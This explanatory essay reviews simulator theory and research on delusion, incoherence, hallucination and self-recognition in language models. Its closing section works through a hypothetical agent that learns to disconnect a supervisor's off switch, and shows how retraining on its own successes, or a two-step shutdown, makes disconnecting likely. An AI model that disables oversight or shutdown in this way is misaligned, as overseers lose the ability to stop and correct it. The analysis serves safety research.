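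It is less clear that the gain came from fixing incoherence. A list of all possible games underrepresents immediate wins, because a winning move ends the game and so leads to only one game on the list from a given position. Suppose the first player can complete a row on their third move. Each of the four other available moves leads to at least two games that this player wins. A model that had learned the list exactly and was conditioned on victory would therefore take the immediate win at most one time in nine. Games against a real opponent correct this, because each move appears in them as often as the agent plays it. Some of the improvement from 0.7125 to 0.8225 may be due to that correction.

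The KL measure gives the theory no clear support. It fell in the first round and rose in the second, and for the agent moving first it ended slightly above where it began. Douglas and colleagues reply that their theory predicts better play after each round but greater coherence only in the limit. They are right about the mathematics. For example, if recorded agents choose a sure win once in 1,001 times and otherwise take an action that succeeds half the time, κ rises for nine rounds, from 0.0004 to 0.059, before it starts to fall. But they claim in the paper's list of contributions that the experiments show retrained models becoming more coherent, which two rounds of tic-tac-toe don't show.

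## What do these results say about language models and simulator theory?

Under simulator theory, a perfect predictive model can still simulate a weak agent. Douglas and colleagues add a formal account of two ways this can happen, which they describe as the same statistical error. In a delusion, the error is about the environment's past, so the agent is wrong about its surroundings. In incoherence, the error is about the agent's future, so it is wrong about what it will do later.

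In janus's analogy of a student sitting an exam, the 2024 paper predicts that the student will give wrong answers to questions that depend on something only the recorded agents knew, and to questions where a good first step pays off only if more good steps follow.

### Hallucination and prompting

The paper makes two conjectures about language models. One, credited to Ortega and colleagues, is that delusions contribute to hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods. Suppose someone asks a model who wrote a research paper, and the model lacks this information and picks "Maxwell" at random. The text now names Maxwell as the author. In the training data, people who named a paper's author usually knew who it was, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author.

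Suppose twenty names are equally plausible, and people who name an author are right 95 per cent of the time. The model's guess is then right 5 per cent of the time. Once the guess is in the text, a model that treats it as a person's statement will continue as if it were 95 per cent likely to be true.

This would explain why a wrong guess persists, but not why the model guesses at all. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the objectives used in training would produce errors even if the training text contained none, and its analysis doesn't depend on next-word prediction. The two accounts are compatible, since a delusion can only begin after a first guess.

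The other conjecture is that incoherence helps explain why language models need careful prompts. The card game shows how this could work. With one expert among a hundred players, the agent opens with a diamond 35 per cent of the time. If half of the players who match a prompt are experts, it does so 82 per cent of the time. The prompt changes only the model's prediction of who will finish the game, since the agent could finish it perfectly in both cases.

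The paper doesn't test either conjecture on a language model. According to the follow-up paper, *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, exactly how prompting conditions a model and how this relates to reinforcement learning are still open questions.

### Models that build on their own mistakes

Later experiments show language models building on their own errors, though not always for the reason the paper gives. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. They marked a turn as correct if the model added properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake didn't automatically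 count as a new one.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Larger models handled long histories better, and those with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the history had no errors, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering showed no such drop, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to succeed at the task rather than to produce a likely continuation. They also note that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers.

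A faulty history suggests that its author is careless, and careless authors tend to make more mistakes. This is closer to the confusion about who is playing in the card game than to an auto-suggestive delusion in the strict sense, since the model could see the dictionary and every word. Here, the inference also makes itself true, because a model that predicts a careless author's next answer gives a careless answer.

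Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested a simpler case. A small model, Qwen3-8B, processed a list of records and numbered each one. Without intervention, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's history, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs. This matches the theory's prediction that outside evidence corrects the error, but a model that simply adds one to the last number it sees would do the same, and Serval does not settle which mechanism is responsible.

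*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) makes the comparison closest to the theory, because it changes only who appears to have made the mistake. It places the same error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. Across 14 models that don't reason before answering, accuracy was on average 64.5 per cent lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own answer. An agent that treated its own words as uninformative guesses would not defer to them in this way.

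Tsui traces the gap to post-training data, where assistants rarely correct themselves. In several ordinary datasets, the typical example contained no correcting words such as "wait" or "however", while the median example in two sets written by reasoning models contained 30 and 170. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3 per cent, and training on 5,306 examples of self-correction reduced it by 76 per cent. The models therefore had the knowledge they needed to correct themselves. But planted errors may exaggerate the problem. Models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of the errors that models had made naturally, even when Tsui presented those errors as the user's.

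Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied errors that arose without tampering in long factual answers. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model was still more reliable. After a supported claim, its next claim was unsupported 29% of the time, compared with 74% for the smallest model, so the ratios imply rates of about 50% and 80% after an unsupported claim. Some of this clustering of errors may come from hard subjects, since neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure detail. Chakrabarti tried to control for this by using only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, but such an answer can still contain a hard passage.

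Another of Chakrabarti's measurements fits the Maxwell example better, because the model was unsure when it guessed and more confident after it had written the guess. Its uncertainty about the next token jumped at the first unsupported claim and fell by half within one token. Its uncertainty about meaning, which a standard hallucination test measures, was about 30 per cent lower on the false claims that followed than on the first one.

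*Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "delusion" differently, to mean a false answer that the model gives with more confidence than its average correct answer. Such an answer can come from a mistake repeated in the training data, even if the model made no earlier guess. Auto-suggestive delusions are also unrelated to the false beliefs that a chatbot's users may develop.

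### When output becomes input

These experiments all take place within a single conversation, but a model's text can also reach later models. People publish it, repeat its explanations and carry out its plans, and developers then train new models on the results. Arguably, a simulator whose output influences its future input stops being a pure simulator. A pure simulator can reduce its prediction errors only by changing its predictions, but this one's errors can also shrink when the world changes to match its predictions.

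Suppose a chatbot produces an unusually clear explanation of a formula. Students adopt the explanation, it spreads into articles, and the next training run strengthens whatever computation produced it, because that computation now predicts the articles well. The model doesn't need to want anything for this to happen. The loop is slow when training is infrequent and uses old data. Fine-tuning, web access and continuous learning speed it up. On this view, they would also lead models to represent themselves in more detail, because the models' own activity would account for more of the text they process.

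Closing the loop in this way doesn't necessarily correct delusions, because it doesn't guarantee feedback from real outcomes. A wrong explanation can spread as easily as a right one, and the articles would then repeat the model's error.

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a 2026 essay, builds a theory of agency on the same loop. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it. "I will pick up the glass" is an action if predicting it makes the arm move, while "the sun will rise" is not. By this definition, the simulated stock trader's "buy" is an action, and its delusion is to infer from it that the price will rise, which is not an action. The essay acknowledges that it lacks a full mathematical model.

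### Is "simulator" the right word?

Some researchers reject the simulator picture itself. In *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, the alignment researcher ryan_greenblatt (2023) gives two reasons for preferring to call language models predictors.

A language model predicts text by accounting for many possible authors, rather than by simulating one. Given the opening of a news story in which the politician John McCain is seen bartending at a seedy nightclub, an OpenAI model gave a probability of about 90 per cent that the text came from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. It presumably couldn't identify which of the paper's writers was responsible, so its prediction covered all of them, along with other possible sources.

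The second is that a model can predict text well but generate it badly. For example, suppose a model's vocabulary includes a token that never occurs in real text. The model gives this token a probability of 1 per cent at every step, and once the token has appeared, the model produces nothing else. This barely affects the model's accuracy on real text, because it only lowers the probability of each correct token by 1 per cent. But when the model writes 1,000 tokens of its own, the useless token has a 99.996 per cent chance of appearing. Similarly, a model could predict real text well and still behave in any way at all once it had a sign that it was generating text.

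The replies were mostly friendly. Evan Hubinger agreed and said he and his co-authors had chosen "predictor" in their own work for similar reasons, but he saw the dispute as mainly about terminology. Lawrence Chan defended "simulator" because it distinguishes the model from its characters. He argued that talk of prediction invites confused questions about whether the model is an agent that wants to minimize its errors. Charlie Steiner thought the real danger was that readers would imagine a simulation of the physical world, when the model only learns how text develops.

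The 2024 paper's results hold regardless of who is right about the word. Its mathematics already uses a mixture of possible agents, which meets the first objection. The second objection applies only to imperfect models, as ryan_greenblatt points out, because the text that a perfect predictor generates has exactly the same distribution as its training data. This is consistent with the claim that even perfect predictors make flawed agents, because that claim concerns sequences that the model writes only part of. A perfect model of the stock trader fails only when a real market, rather than the model itself, supplies the results.

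### Recognizing one's own text

Experiments can now partly answer whether a model can tell that it is generating text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Jack Lindsey measured the entropy of models' predictions, which is lower when a model is more certain of the next token. Five post-trained models from different developers answered the same 20 questions, and each model then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The base version of one of them, Llama-3.1-70B, was trained only to predict text and showed almost no difference.

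The paper's headline figure is that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text, but the gap depends heavily on model size. In a comparison with answers from a fixed set of other models, the gap was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) in models with about 70 billion.

The researchers also followed one model, OLMo-3 with 32 billion parameters, through its post-training:

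| Stage | Lower entropy on its own text? |
|---|---|
| Base model | No |
| After training on example answers | Only when the text appears as the assistant's turn |
| After training on preferences between answers | Yes, in every format |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | Yes, by a wider margin |

The second and third stages used text that the model had not generated during that training, which complicates the idea that a model must train on its own output before it treats that output differently. The researchers suggest that the different treatment could come from two effects that reinforce each other. Post-training makes a model more confident when it writes as the assistant, so its own text contains few surprises, and even base models become more confident after unsurprising text. In support of this, they found an internal representation of how surprising the last token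 was, and showed that changing it changed the entropy of the next prediction.

Another of their experiments is relevant to the game of 20 questions, in which a model need not have picked an object. They asked models 50 times to "think of a food" and explain why it was interesting, and did the same for seven other subjects. The post-trained model wrote about the same few topics much more often than the base model did. The researchers then gave the post-trained model an open question, let it answer, and replaced its stored representation of the question with that of a specific one, such as a request to describe haggis. In all eight subjects, they could make the model report that someone else had written the start of its answer. A post-trained model therefore seems to choose a topic before it begins to write, so the idea that a model hasn't chosen anything fits base models better.

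The study measures self-recognition, not delusion or incoherence, and its results could suggest that models are either less or more prone to these problems. A model that can recognize its own text has the information it needs to discount its own guesses. But lower entropy means that the model is more confident after reading its own words, which could equally reinforce a wrong guess. Testing this would require comparing the model's confidence in a fact with the evidence for it. The models tested were also much less capable than the leading ones, and the questions were simple, without the tool outputs and documents that fill an AI agent's context.

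### The off switch

The same property that makes simulated agents play badly could make some of them safer. Suppose an agent plays a video game while a supervisor holds an off switch. In 1 per cent of games, the supervisor presses the switch and the agent scores nothing. The agent can disconnect the switch without penalty, so an agent trained to maximize its score will learn to do this as early as possible.

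A simulated agent conditioned on a high score probably won't disconnect the switch. It does what successful players did, who hardly ever touched the switch because they usually won without doing so. If about one recorded player in a thousand disconnected it, the odds of disconnecting are about 1 to 1,000 before conditioning on success. Assuming that the agent otherwise always wins, disconnecting raises its chance of success from 99 to 100 per cent, so conditioning on success changes the odds only to about 1 to 990.

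Retraining on the agent's own successful games multiplies the odds by the same factor each time. After about 690 rounds, the agent is as likely to disconnect the switch as to leave it alone, and the odds keep rising from there. The number of rounds depends on how often the supervisor would otherwise shut the agent down:

| Chance of shutdown | Odds of disconnecting multiply each round by | Rounds until the odds are even |
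|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | about 690 |
| 10% | 1.11 | about 66 |
| 50% | 2 | about 10 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1 |

The last row shows that the protection is fragile. If shutting the agent down takes two steps, and the second nearly always follows the first, then almost all the players who still won after the first step did so by disconnecting the switch. Asking for success at that point makes the agent as likely as not to disconnect it, without any retraining. The protection also depends on the recordings. If players often disconnected the switch for other reasons, the agent will too, and if none ever did, exact retraining will never teach it to. Each round assumes perfect learning from unlimited games, so 690 rounds can't be converted into an amount of real training.

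Retraining on real outcomes makes the agent better at its task but also gradually teaches it that being switched off lowers its score, so the remedy for the limitations conflicts with the safety argument for keeping them. Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might sometimes keep the limitations on purpose, by designing training data that leaves a powerful simulated agent mistaken about what it can control or which long plans it could carry out. This would restrain the agent only until someone trained it on the actual results of its actions.
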